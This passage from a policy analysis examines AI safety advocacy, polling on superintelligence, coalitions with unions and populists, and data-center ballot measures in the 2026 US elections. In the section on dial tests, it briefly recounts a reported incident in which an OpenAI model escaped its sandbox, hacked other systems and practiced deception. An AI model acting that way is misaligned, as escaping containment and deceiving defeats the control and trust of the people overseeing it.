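The far left makes the same charge in terms of class. The World Socialist Web Site calls the Future of Life Institute a lobby that takes money from the same billionaires its speakers denounce as oligarchs. Some advocates share a milder form of this worry. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticizes the company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in AI safety risk being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would really hurt them.

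Critics on the right complain that a rich, well-connected minority is frightening the public to control an American industry. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI. Industry super PACs say "doomers" want regulation that would favor Anthropic. Josh Hawley's attack on transhumanism is aimed at the people who build AI, but it could also apply to safety advocates who would welcome superintelligence if it were safe.

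Sacks is a wealthy technology investor, so he is poorly placed to accuse others of being remote from ordinary people. More importantly, an idea that started at Stanford can still be true. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction charge into steps and questions each one. For instance, critics blame talk of existential risk for hype and investment in AI, but ChatGPT could easily have caused the investment, which in turn could have caused the worry.

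None of this shows whether the advocates' background puts working-class voters off. That depends on what those voters know about the advocates, which is probably very little.

### How widely people share the fear

The best reply to the charge of elitism is that most people already fear superhuman AI. When Blue Rose Research asked what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans, 69% expected it to be mostly harmful to people and 17% mostly beneficial. Optimists and pessimists were about even when the same firm asked about AI's future development in general.

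People can answer "harmful" for different reasons, though. A bookkeeper who expects to lose her job to a smarter machine would give the same answer as someone who expects to be killed by one. The question also asks people to imagine that such AI exists, so they can think it would be harmful and still regard it as science fiction.

Advocates' own polls measure support for policies. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely voters in February, found that 69% wanted to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can develop it safely, while 9% disagreed. In an earlier poll for the institute, 64% supported waiting and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark cited the 5% to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which overstates the result because the other 95% includes people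 who are unsure.

Neither poll report gives results by education. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, non-graduates were almost as likely as graduates to want no AI smarter than humans until companies show they can control it, even though this is the demand that sounds most like science fiction.

The public doesn't seem to worry much about existential risk from AI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people rank it last among possible concerns about AI, behind job losses and the effect on human relationships. People may readily agree that uncontrollable AI would be bad, then not think about it for months.

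### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi tested the left's charge in three experiments in the first half of 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about catastrophic dangers from AI. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated possible outcomes of AI. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that were still statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

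| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people take existential risk somewhat more seriously. The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point drop in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger Study 3. If anything, stories about catastrophe made people a little more worried about present harms. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

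But a person rating two dangers can rate both highly, while a legislature has to choose which bill to debate and a foundation has to choose which group to fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result doesn't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding or regulators' attention. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, believes that the money behind the rival camps has already made policymakers treat AI safety as a matter of taking sides, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

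Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology and gender and did not report results by education. Their experiments are evidence against the idea that extinction stories make people care less about job losses, but they can't show whether people with and without degrees respond to those stories in the same way.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Which message works best is a more practical question for campaigners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Seismic Foundation, compared 18 messages on six themes in a survey of 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time, and saw each message about three times. Unlike in an ordinary poll, people couldn't rate every message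 highly.

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, which was strongest among Trump voters and the oldest people. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse. Existential risk came last overall and was worst or second-worst for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The test has two weaknesses. It only ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-ranked of the six could still persuade many people. It also measures which message people find compelling, but not whether they would sign or attend anything. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. That makes it harder to turn fear of unemployment into votes for AI rules.

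Trippenbach and colleagues discuss differences by age, gender, parenthood and presidential vote, but not by education. They cite the foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, in which people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned about AI's negative effects. They think this is because well-off people see AI as part of a system that works for them, while people with less money see it as one more part of a system that doesn't. If so, working-class voters' dislike of AI has little to do with AI itself, and technical arguments about model behavior would not address it.

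Yet the study recommends starting with two other groups, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", partly because they vote at high rates, know about AI and are inclined to take civic action. This makes sense on a small budget, but turnout and civic activity both tend to rise with education. Safety groups could therefore run much better campaigns by following this advice and still miss most of the working class.

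### A real incident persuaded people when executives did not

Expert warnings about AI may persuade conservatives less than liberals. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to show how they felt as they listened. The first message was that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, according to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

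In the second round, the firm used a true story instead of the executives. In what campaigners call the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked other systems and practiced deception. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that participants, who had earlier suspected fearmongering, now saw future catastrophe as a real possibility.

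This evidence is suggestive at best. The summary gives no dial scores or number of participants. The script also changed in other ways, including an added admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood, which may by itself have made skeptics more receptive. The groups differed by ideology and gender, so the results can't be broken down by class. Still, people need less faith in experts to believe an account of something that happened than to believe a forecast, and that should matter most to those who distrust experts.

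Participants also supported all six policies in the first script whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. These included federal testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" for emergencies and more local say over data centers. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, much as non-graduates in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred simple limits to new federal powers. Advocates may not need to convince voters about extinction risk to get them to support safety rules, but they would still need to give those voters a reason to care whether the rules pass.

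### What the populist videos showed

Populist messages about AI can change how people vote, but they may not increase support for AI regulation. Blue Rose Research combined experiments on more than 1,000 social media videos from January 2025 to March 2026. The videos covered many topics, and those with a populist message about AI raised support for Democrats more than the other videos did.

Its example video warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years and that corporations will keep the profits. It promises a guaranteed job, income protection up to $250,000, health care and housing, all paid for by companies and billionaires that profit from AI. The video proposes no limit on what anyone may build, so a viewer who liked it may have responded to the free health care.

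The experiments measured support for Democrats, which is weak evidence about viewers' attitudes to restrictive AI policy. They did not measure whether viewers wanted models tested or data centers stopped, whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI, or whether AI would matter more to them than grocery prices on election day. The slides also don't show the effect by education, so the videos could have worked mainly on graduates who already leaned Democratic.

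The result also seems to conflict with the Seismic Foundation's test, in which messages about inequality did poorly. Perhaps attacks on the rich work better when they come with a promise of a job. The two tests also measured different things, party support in one and which message people found most compelling in the other.

Battiston and colleagues came closer to measuring action. In their experiment, a pessimistic political statement about AI and jobs raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. About 43% of all participants said they would sign one, but only around 3% did so when they got the link. In a smaller follow-up survey about two months later, the effect on policy opinions had disappeared. The closest result to a class comparison is for people who were not in work, education or training.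 Political statements about AI reduced polarization overall but increased it in this group, and made its members more likely to favor one of the more extreme petitions.

One reason for the lack of results by class is that they would need large samples. Suppose a message persuades graduates and non-graduates at rates five points apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap on a yes-or-no question that divides opinion about evenly, a researcher needs a standard error of about 1.8 points (5 / 2.8). That takes about 3,100 people in each of four groups (graduates and non-graduates, with and without the message), or about 12,500 in all, which is more than took part in Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments combined.

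### Attempts at an alliance

Since late 2025, safety advocates have looked for allies who already have an audience. The Future of Life Institute has taken part in at least four joint efforts, which differ considerably in content.

| Joint effort | Allies | What it asks for on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, evangelical leaders | A prohibition until it is safe and the public accepts it |
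| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | Union bodies, churches, conservative and progressive groups | The same, as one of 33 principles |
| Work with Florida agencies, March 2026 | Ron DeSantis | Nothing |
| Letter to Congress on workers, spring 2026 | Unions and progressive groups | Nothing |

The right-wing media hosts Bannon and Beck signed the first statement when it came out on October 22, 2025, alongside the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio (Reuters, *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, 2025). It had almost 65,000 signatures within weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute. The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Requiring public buy-in makes the statement easier for a populist to sign, because it gives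 ordinary people a veto that experts can't overrule.

The wording also hides a disagreement between signatories. In the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Bengio discusses how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who also signed, calls creating it immoral and completely unnecessary. They agree on a prohibition only while nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe.

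The declaration of March 2026 grew out of a secret meeting in January, when about 90 people, including church leaders, union representatives and Trump supporters, gathered in a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else would be there. At least 94% of attendees approved each position in the final text, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026). The institute invited nobody from the AI industry, whereas in 2017 Altman and Musk had endorsed the principles from its conference at Asilomar, California. Emilia Javorsky, one of the institute's directors, called the change "a very deliberate design choice", because corporate interests tend to take over such events.

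The new principles sound much more like populism than the old appeals did. They cover jobs, concentrated power, children and family life. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Aguirre's attack on Silicon Valley's "reckless race-to-replace humans". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, accuses the technology industry and the federal government of a "transhumanist project", which is close to Hawley's language. The institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

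The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the teachers' union AFT and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA were among the signers, so some labor bodies have endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence. The AFL-CIO itself did not sign, and Nguyen corrected an early version of her article that listed it by mistake. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, spoke at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in September, but the federation's own AI program still does not include a halt.

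Churches could take the message to people unions don't reach. The National Association of Evangelicals' president, Walter Kim, endorsed both the statement and the declaration, and evangelical churches have many members without degrees. But there seems to be no evidence yet that churchgoers have heard about the declaration from their pastors, or that it changed their minds. There seems to be no such evidence for most of the other signers either. The Future of Life Institute lists well over 200 organizations, but many are small companies and consultancies with no members to mobilize.

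### What each side gains

These alliances give safety advocates more supporters and better messengers. A teacher or a pastor can speak about AI to people who would ignore a researcher from Berkeley, and a senator has more reason to fear a union than a think tank. The advocates' new allies gain money, staff and technical knowledge. Randi Weingarten, president of the AFT, told Nguyen that her union could have pressed for child safety on its own, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and allies from the other party joined in.

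Such alliances also have drawbacks. The World Socialist Web Site denounced Shuler and Weingarten for appearing at the assembly with Bannon and Amy Kremer, whose former group organized the rally before the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol. Few union members read that site, but many would dislike seeing their leaders with Bannon and Kremer. Union leaders also risk looking like the junior partners of technology billionaires. Advocates could lose their standing as neutral experts, which they need when they advise officials on how to test AI models.

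The larger danger for advocates is that the alliance succeeds without reducing catastrophic risk. Gage treats AI safety advocates and "AI populists" as separate factions, and explained in an earlier edition that the populists start by asking who has power. They regard job losses and surveillance as real harms and also as "organizing gateways" to demands about wealth, and they can make that case without mentioning extinction.

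*I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with safety advocates, makes the case for merging the two causes. The writer managed New York mayor Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign and now advises Guardrails Alliance, a political group that opposes the AI industry. The post argues that any rule that meaningfully reduces existential risk will also reduce AI companies' profits, so advocates are in a fight against corporate power whether they like it or not, and should expect no help from Anthropic or OpenAI.

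That seems right about strict rules such as a pause, but the reverse doesn't hold. Many rules would cost AI companies money without making their models safer, such as a tax on firms that replace workers, required layoff notices, or a requirement that data centers supply their own power. If a town blocks a data center over electricity prices and the developer comes back with its own gas turbines, the residents get what they asked for, but the company can still train the same model.

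The Florida partnership shows how this can happen. DeSantis directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions, according to a summary published with Hardin's announcement. Both may help troubled teenagers, but neither would address a system that escapes human control. Similarly, the coalition that the institute launched at the September assembly includes a "freeze AI" campaign. But Kremer's current group, Humans First, which also signed the declaration, was on a 35-stop national "Data Center Revolt" tour.

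Trippenbach and colleagues are more hopeful, expecting everyday worries to make AI a bigger political issue and so create demand for deeper measures. That could happen, since legislators who have hired staff and held hearings on chatbots are better prepared for a bill on dangerous models. But they might instead pass a chatbot bill, tell voters they have dealt with AI and move on. None of the message tests followed people long enough to show which outcome is more likely.

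Advocates could reduce the risk by insisting on rules that serve both safety and workers, such as independent testing, liability for harm and protection for employees who report dangers. They could also put a safety rule and a worker rule in the same bill, so that neither side can win its own rule and then abandon the other's. A halt is harder for both sides to support because it would eliminate construction work.

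Unions face the opposite danger. Congress could offer safety advocates federal testing of advanced models in exchange for overriding state AI laws, including the workplace rules that unions have won in California. That possibility makes the letter on workers somewhat important. The Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups organized the letter. Its signatories don't mention catastrophic risk, but they demand that federal law be "a floor, not a ceiling" for the states. Two groups that work on AI safety, Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, signed from the start. The Future of Life Institute signed only after the letter had gone to Congress, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The Future of Life Institute gave up little by signing late, but accepting such a deal would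 now break its public commitment.

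## Did working-class opposition to AI show in the 2026 elections?

The 2026 election results so far don't show working-class opposition to AI that was distinct from other voters' opposition. On November 3, voters rejected data centers by wide margins in both working-class towns and better-educated places. Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against data centers, won both chambers of Congress the same day. But hardly any voters named AI as the issue that decided their vote, and none of the local measures set rules for how companies develop or test AI.

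### The local votes on data centers

Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to Bonatesta (2026) in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a newsletter article for the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Voters passed 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and defeated 13 that would have allowed or endorsed them. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, counted 47 measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, and found that opponents won 46. Across all 47, opponents received 73% of roughly 260,000 votes, and their median share was about 77%.

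The places varied in size and in how strongly they supported restrictions. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% of more than 10,000 ballots favored restrictions. In Alhambra, a Los Angeles suburb of about 80,000 people, 83% of the ballots counted by November 8 favored cementing the city's ban. The restrictive side's narrowest win was in Sprigg Township, Ohio, where it got 53% in a vote with 627 ballots.

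Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected rezoning for a data center even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart over the summer. The city council had rezoned about 546 acres for the project in February. According to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*, the project would have cost $6 billion, and opponents needed 1,122 valid signatures to force a vote, equal to 35% of the turnout in the last election for governor. That puts the turnout at about 3,200, a very small electorate. Residents overturned all four rezonings, each by about 80%.

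Margins depended heavily on what the measure asked. The table gives Lundry's averages.

| What voters decided | Measures | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Whether they wanted data centers (advisory) | 10 | 81% |
| A specific project | 6 | 79% |
| A ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| A moratorium or pause (all in Maine) | 7 | 74% |
| A ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
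| A procedure that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, requires developers of very large data centers to post a bond before they seek a tax break. It passed with 87% of the vote.

Opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a procedural measure that would have required an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. Sprigg Township voted on whether to adopt zoning, without which it had no power over plans to put a data center on the site of a former power plant. Zoning limits what all landowners can do, so some people who voted no may also have disliked the data center.

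Across all 47 measures, the restrictive side averaged 76% when the words "data center" appeared on the ballot and 64% when they didn't. The wording may have won votes, but the measures without those words were mostly different kinds of rules, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the rule.

Opponents of data centers had already won all six local votes on the issue that Bonatesta counted in 2026 before the November elections. In one, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to make the city ask them before it creates a large tax district of the kind that can help finance a development.

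### Did less educated places oppose data centers more?

Nobody seems to have compared the results with census data by town or precinct. Results from two cities suggest that education made little difference. In Census Bureau surveys, roughly a fifth of adults in Wilmington have a bachelor's degree, compared with more than a third in Alhambra, yet both cities voted against data centers by about four to one. But the ballot questions differed, and two cities are far too few to establish a pattern.

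Even a full comparison of places could mislead. Suppose a developer wants to build one data center beside houses in Town A, where 20% of voters are graduates, and another on an industrial estate far from houses in Town B, where 50% are. The figures below are invented.

| | Non-graduates for a ban | Graduates for a ban | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town A (20% graduates) | 80% | 90% | 82% |
| Town B (50% graduates) | 60% | 70% | 65% |

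Opposition is 17 points higher in the less educated town, although graduates are more opposed than non-graduates in both towns. The project's location explains the difference between the towns. Inferring from results like these that less educated people are more opposed is known as the ecological fallacy.

In a typical town that voted on data centers, a majority of voters without a degree almost certainly opposed them, because the margins were so large. The median result was 77% in favor of a restriction. In a town where 57% of voters have no degree, as in the 2024 national exit poll, graduates could have contributed at most 43 of those 77 points, even if they all voted for the restriction. The other 34 points must have come from non-graduates, which means that at least about 60% of them supported it. In a town where three quarters of voters have no degree, the minimum is 69%. Whether non-graduates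 were more opposed to data centers than graduates remains unknown, because in the first town a 77% result is compatible with anything from 47% to 100% support for the restriction among graduates.

These towns are also unrepresentative of the country. Most voted because somebody wanted to build there or residents feared somebody would, and opponents had often organized a petition first. The votes cast on these measures were a tiny fraction of the national total.

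Polls of individuals avoid the ecological problem, and the poll with the clearest breakdown by education contradicts the idea of a working-class revolt. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) surveyed 1,100 likely voters on July 19 and 20 and found that 63% opposed a data center in or near their community, up from 42% in December 2025.

| Education | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
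|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | 52% | 79% | +27 |
| College degree | 47% | 72% | +25 |
| High school | 28% | 37% | +9 |

The 35-point gap between college and high school graduates is far too large to be due to chance, and much larger than the three-point gap between college graduates and non-graduates that Quinnipiac University found in March. The results differ partly because Emerson's high school group leaves out people who attended college without finishing a four-year degree. Most of those people must have opposed data centers too, or overall opposition could hardly have reached 63%. The two pollsters also recruit people differently, as Emerson uses text messages and an online panel, and opinion may have changed between March and July. Neither poll found non-graduates more opposed than graduates.

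Exit polls could have answered this question, since they record voters' education and several included a question about data centers, but no breakdown of those answers by education appears to have been published. In the CBS News exit poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, including 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans. Majorities in urban, suburban and rural areas were opposed.

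### Cognetti against Bresnahan in northeastern Pennsylvania

Pennsylvania's 8th Congressional District is a good place to look for a working-class vote against AI. It covers Lackawanna, Pike and Wayne counties, according to Spotlight PA's *Paige Cognetti wins PA’s 8th Congressional District* (2026). It also includes part of Monroe County. In census surveys, roughly 20% to 30% of adults in these counties have a bachelor's degree, below the national share.

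Paige Cognetti, the Democratic mayor of Scranton, ran for Congress against Rob Bresnahan, a first-term Republican. In July she released a television ad against data centers with the line "we're not for sale" (WGAU, *Democrat's TV ad targets data centers*, 2026). She won, returning the seat to the Democrats after one Republican term (Hedes, *Cognetti unseats Bresnahan for Monroe congressional seat*, 2026).

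"Not for sale" is a populist slogan, and it suited the rest of Paige Cognetti's campaign as well as the data center issue. Associated Press' *Democrat Paige Cognetti wins election to U.S. House* (2026) described her as an independent-minded Democrat who campaigned on fighting corruption in city government. Her opponent, Bresnahan, had campaigned against stock trading by members of Congress and then made about 600 trades, according to Raw Story's *Dem flips Trump district blue* (2026). Voters who thought he was out for himself could have voted against him regardless of their views on data centers.

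The national swing is an even simpler explanation. Bresnahan won the seat in 2024 by less than two points. According to the surveys Mesa compared, the Republican lead among non-college voters in House elections fell by 11 points nationwide between 2024 and 2026, so a seat this close and this working-class would probably have changed hands whatever Cognetti said about data centers. A better test would be whether Bresnahan lost more ground in precincts near proposed data centers than in similar precincts farther away, but no study seems to have checked this.

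### Brown against Husted in Ohio

Data centers were a more prominent issue in Ohio's Senate race. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and former senator, ran ads that called the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". Brown won by about five points. About three in ten adults in the state have a bachelor's degree. Ohio ballots also included 21 of the local data center measures that day.

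The best evidence that the attack hurt Husted is an August memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee, which reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The committee had no reason to flatter Brown, though it may have exaggerated the danger to get Husted or his donors to act. By then the two candidates were fairly close on policy, as Husted had written the bill that would make technology companies pay for their data centers' power supply. So voters who punished him over data centers were probably reacting to what they believed about his record.

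Brown also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had been an ally of unions for decades and opposed NAFTA in the 1990s, so he could attack big companies and sound sincere. He lost his Senate seat in 2024 by a little under four points, so his 2026 result, against a different opponent, was a swing of about nine points toward him. That is slightly smaller than the national swing among non-college voters in House races. The ads may well have helped him, but he could have won by as much without them.

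Other winners took a harder line than Brown. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reported that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia all had platforms with tough positions on data centers. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new approvals and beat Governor Greg Abbott, who had grown more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, who had once supported the industry, also became more skeptical of it and won another term.

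### How much did AI matter to voters?

Estimates of the share of votes that AI influenced range from 1% to 57%, and most of the difference comes from how pollsters asked the question. Lundry compared several of the polls, including an online survey of 1,952 registered voters that TrueDot.ai conducted on October 29 and OpenAI paid for. The 1% figure comes from Cygnal, a Republican polling firm whose founder, Brent Buchanan, described its post-election results at a webinar. Mills (2026) reported his remarks in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

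| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot.ai, half the sample | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced my vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in my vote | 56% |
| TrueDot.ai, other half | Data centers influenced my vote (after a yes-or-no question first) | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were "crucial" | about 25% |
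| TrueDot.ai | Data centers were the most important issue in my vote | 3% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centers are the most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI was what drove my vote | 1% |

TrueDot split its sample at random to test how much the wording mattered. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% reported an influence. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked "how much" only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported an influence. With nearly 1,000 people in each half, a gap of more than about four or five points is unlikely to be due to chance, so the 24-point gap is real. OpenAI, the poll's sponsor, had an interest in a low number, but the random split makes it hard to blame the gap on the sponsor.

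The exit poll's 56% also looks less impressive beside the results for other issues NBC asked about. Voters could rate every issue a crucial or major factor, and many gave that rating to several. Ninety percent gave it to government corruption, 89% to the cost of living, 74% to the war in Iran and 73% to immigration enforcement.

On the other hand, asking voters for their single most important issue understates how much other issues matter to them. A voter who picks the cost of living may be thinking of her electricity bill and blaming a data center for it. In the TrueDot survey, higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes this argument and adds that nobody would have named data centers in 2024. Reason is a libertarian magazine that favors data centers, so the argument was a concession.

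In January, Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but found that it was rising fastest, which fits both readings. The November polls suggest that AI kept rising as an issue because of data centers, while the technology itself stayed a minor concern. None of these pollsters appears to have published a breakdown by education or income of how much these issues mattered to voters. Low-income voters have the most reason to care about electricity bills, since about one in five Americans told Consumer Reports that they had cut back on groceries to pay theirs. Data centers plausibly mattered more to them, but nobody has measured this.

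### Did the backlash help Democrats win Congress?

Writers on the left quickly interpreted the election as a verdict on the technology industry. In *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, published in The Intercept, Mansoor (2026) wrote that voters had fought back against "tech oligarchs". Garofalo (2026), who works for Economic Liberties, a group that campaigns against corporate power, made the fullest case in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, writing that the election gave economic populism "a national stamp of approval". Garofalo compared the anger at data center developers to the anger at banks in 2008. In this account, people see that their taxes helped pay for a large, noisy building, that officials agreed to keep its details secret, and that it will run technology that threatens their jobs.

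Garofalo also listed high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of the president's party as causes, so the claim is only that AI was one cause among several. The article overstates some of its evidence. It reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers crucial and 56% called them a major factor, which would total 79%. According to Lundry, 56% is the total for both answers.

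Four survey researchers at the University of Massachusetts made the more cautious argument, in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry may have contributed to their losses. In their August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of respondents and 52% of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. The survey shows that the industry was unpopular, but it can't show that anyone switched parties over it. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans who dislike data centers still voted Republican.

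A post-election survey that Hart Research conducted for Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy, offers better evidence of a partisan effect. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) summarized the results. Voters in battleground districts gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers, while Climate Power said neither party had an edge in August. They agreed, by 56% to 20%, that Trump and the Republicans had put data centers ahead of the American people. Voters blamed data centers for higher energy prices more than they blamed anything else, including oil and gas companies.

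The change since August suggests that voters learned during the campaign which party to blame. It may also reflect that partisans tend to prefer their own candidate's party on any issue a pollster raises. Democrats did well enough in 2026 that they would probably have led on most issues. A 21-point lead on an issue also wins few votes if voters have other issues in mind.

Other evidence suggests that campaigning against data centers did not help candidates. Campaign operatives in both parties told the New York Post shortly before the election that messages against data centers were performing poorly. Reason cited an analysis in which Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. Its explanation is that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing them. This is possible, but it makes the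 theory hard to refute, because good results for those Democrats would also have counted in its favor. Another possible explanation is that candidates in difficult districts were the most willing to try the issue.

An issue that matters to very few people can still decide a close race. Suppose data centers were the main issue for 3% of voters, who would otherwise have split evenly between the parties, and three quarters of them voted Democratic because of it. The Democratic margin would grow by 1.5 points (0.03 × (0.75 − 0.25)). With Cygnal's figure of 1%, it would grow by half a point. A shift of either size could have decided a handful of House seats but is far too small to explain a national landslide.

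### Super PACs and campaign ads

Leading the Future, the best-funded political group supporting the AI industry, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing from Silicon Valley investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. Its affiliated groups supported candidates of both parties. Chow (2026) wrote in the Time article *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that super PACs supporting the industry struggled to turn their spending into victories.

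Counting victories may understate the influence of the AI industry's super PACs, however. If Greg Casar is right that fear of their spending keeps candidates quiet about AI, they had an effect even in races they stayed out of. The threat didn't stop candidates from attacking data centers. Campaigns and outside groups spent $311 million on ads that mentioned AI data centers, in 137 races across 42 states, according to AdImpact figures cited by Climate Power. Democrats accounted for $234 million and Republicans for $71 million. Those totals include the full cost of any ad that mentions data centers, even if most of the ad is about something else, such as grocery prices. Still, ordinary campaign advertising evidently did far more than any AI super PAC to bring the subject to voters' attention.

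Supporters of regulation also had money, including a $40 million donation from Anthropic. The two sides clashed most clearly in a Manhattan district that is among the richest and best educated in the country, where Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of AI safety legislation. Voters there, most of whom had degrees, were choosing between Democrats, so the race is a poor guide to how working-class voters elsewhere would respond to the same argument.

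It is unclear whether any AI super PAC deliberately backed populists. Pro-industry groups have little reason to, except perhaps when a populist stays quiet about AI. Groups that want regulation have a stronger motive, but a candidate who promises to stop data centers is an awkward ally for a network that takes money from Anthropic, which needs data centers to train and run its models. Their backing might not help the candidate much either, because someone who tells voters she is not for sale would have to explain why an AI company is paying for her ads.

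### Opposing a building is different from wanting AI rules

Stockton University polled New Jersey voters, who split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally. Fifty-two percent opposed them in New Jersey, and 65% opposed them in their own town. So at least a quarter of voters (65% minus 40%) opposed a data center in their town without opposing data centers nationally. These voters would have voted for a local ban but might see no need for a national moratorium, let alone rules for AI models.

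A local vote also takes much less organizing. Opponents in Wilmington needed just over 1,100 signatures, while a campaign to ban large data centers throughout Ohio needed 413,487. The statewide measure did not reach the November ballot. It would have been a better test of public opinion, since most Ohioans don't live beside a proposed site.

People mostly objected to living near a data center or paying for one. In the TrueDot survey, 23% named electricity bills as their main worry, and 15% named harm from AI. When the University of Massachusetts team asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% mentioned their quality of life. At least one successful measure, in Emporia, Kansas, banned some kinds of battery storage.

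Some of the opposition seems to be about AI, though. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" buildings where nobody really works, and some wondered whether the buildings would be used to spy on people. When the moderators explained that data centers also run services such as Netflix, participants replied that Netflix was already working fine. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same webinar as Buchanan, thinks wider anxiety about AI shapes how people see data centers. He also saw little difference in how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the measures.

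Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, heard something closer to a working-class complaint from young union members in Michigan. They feared spending years learning a skilled job, and going into debt for it, only for AI to take it over. But he found that voters were mostly angry about losing control over their lives in general, and he warned against treating local votes as a national mandate. Some places want the investment, and he does not think the country should stop building data centers.

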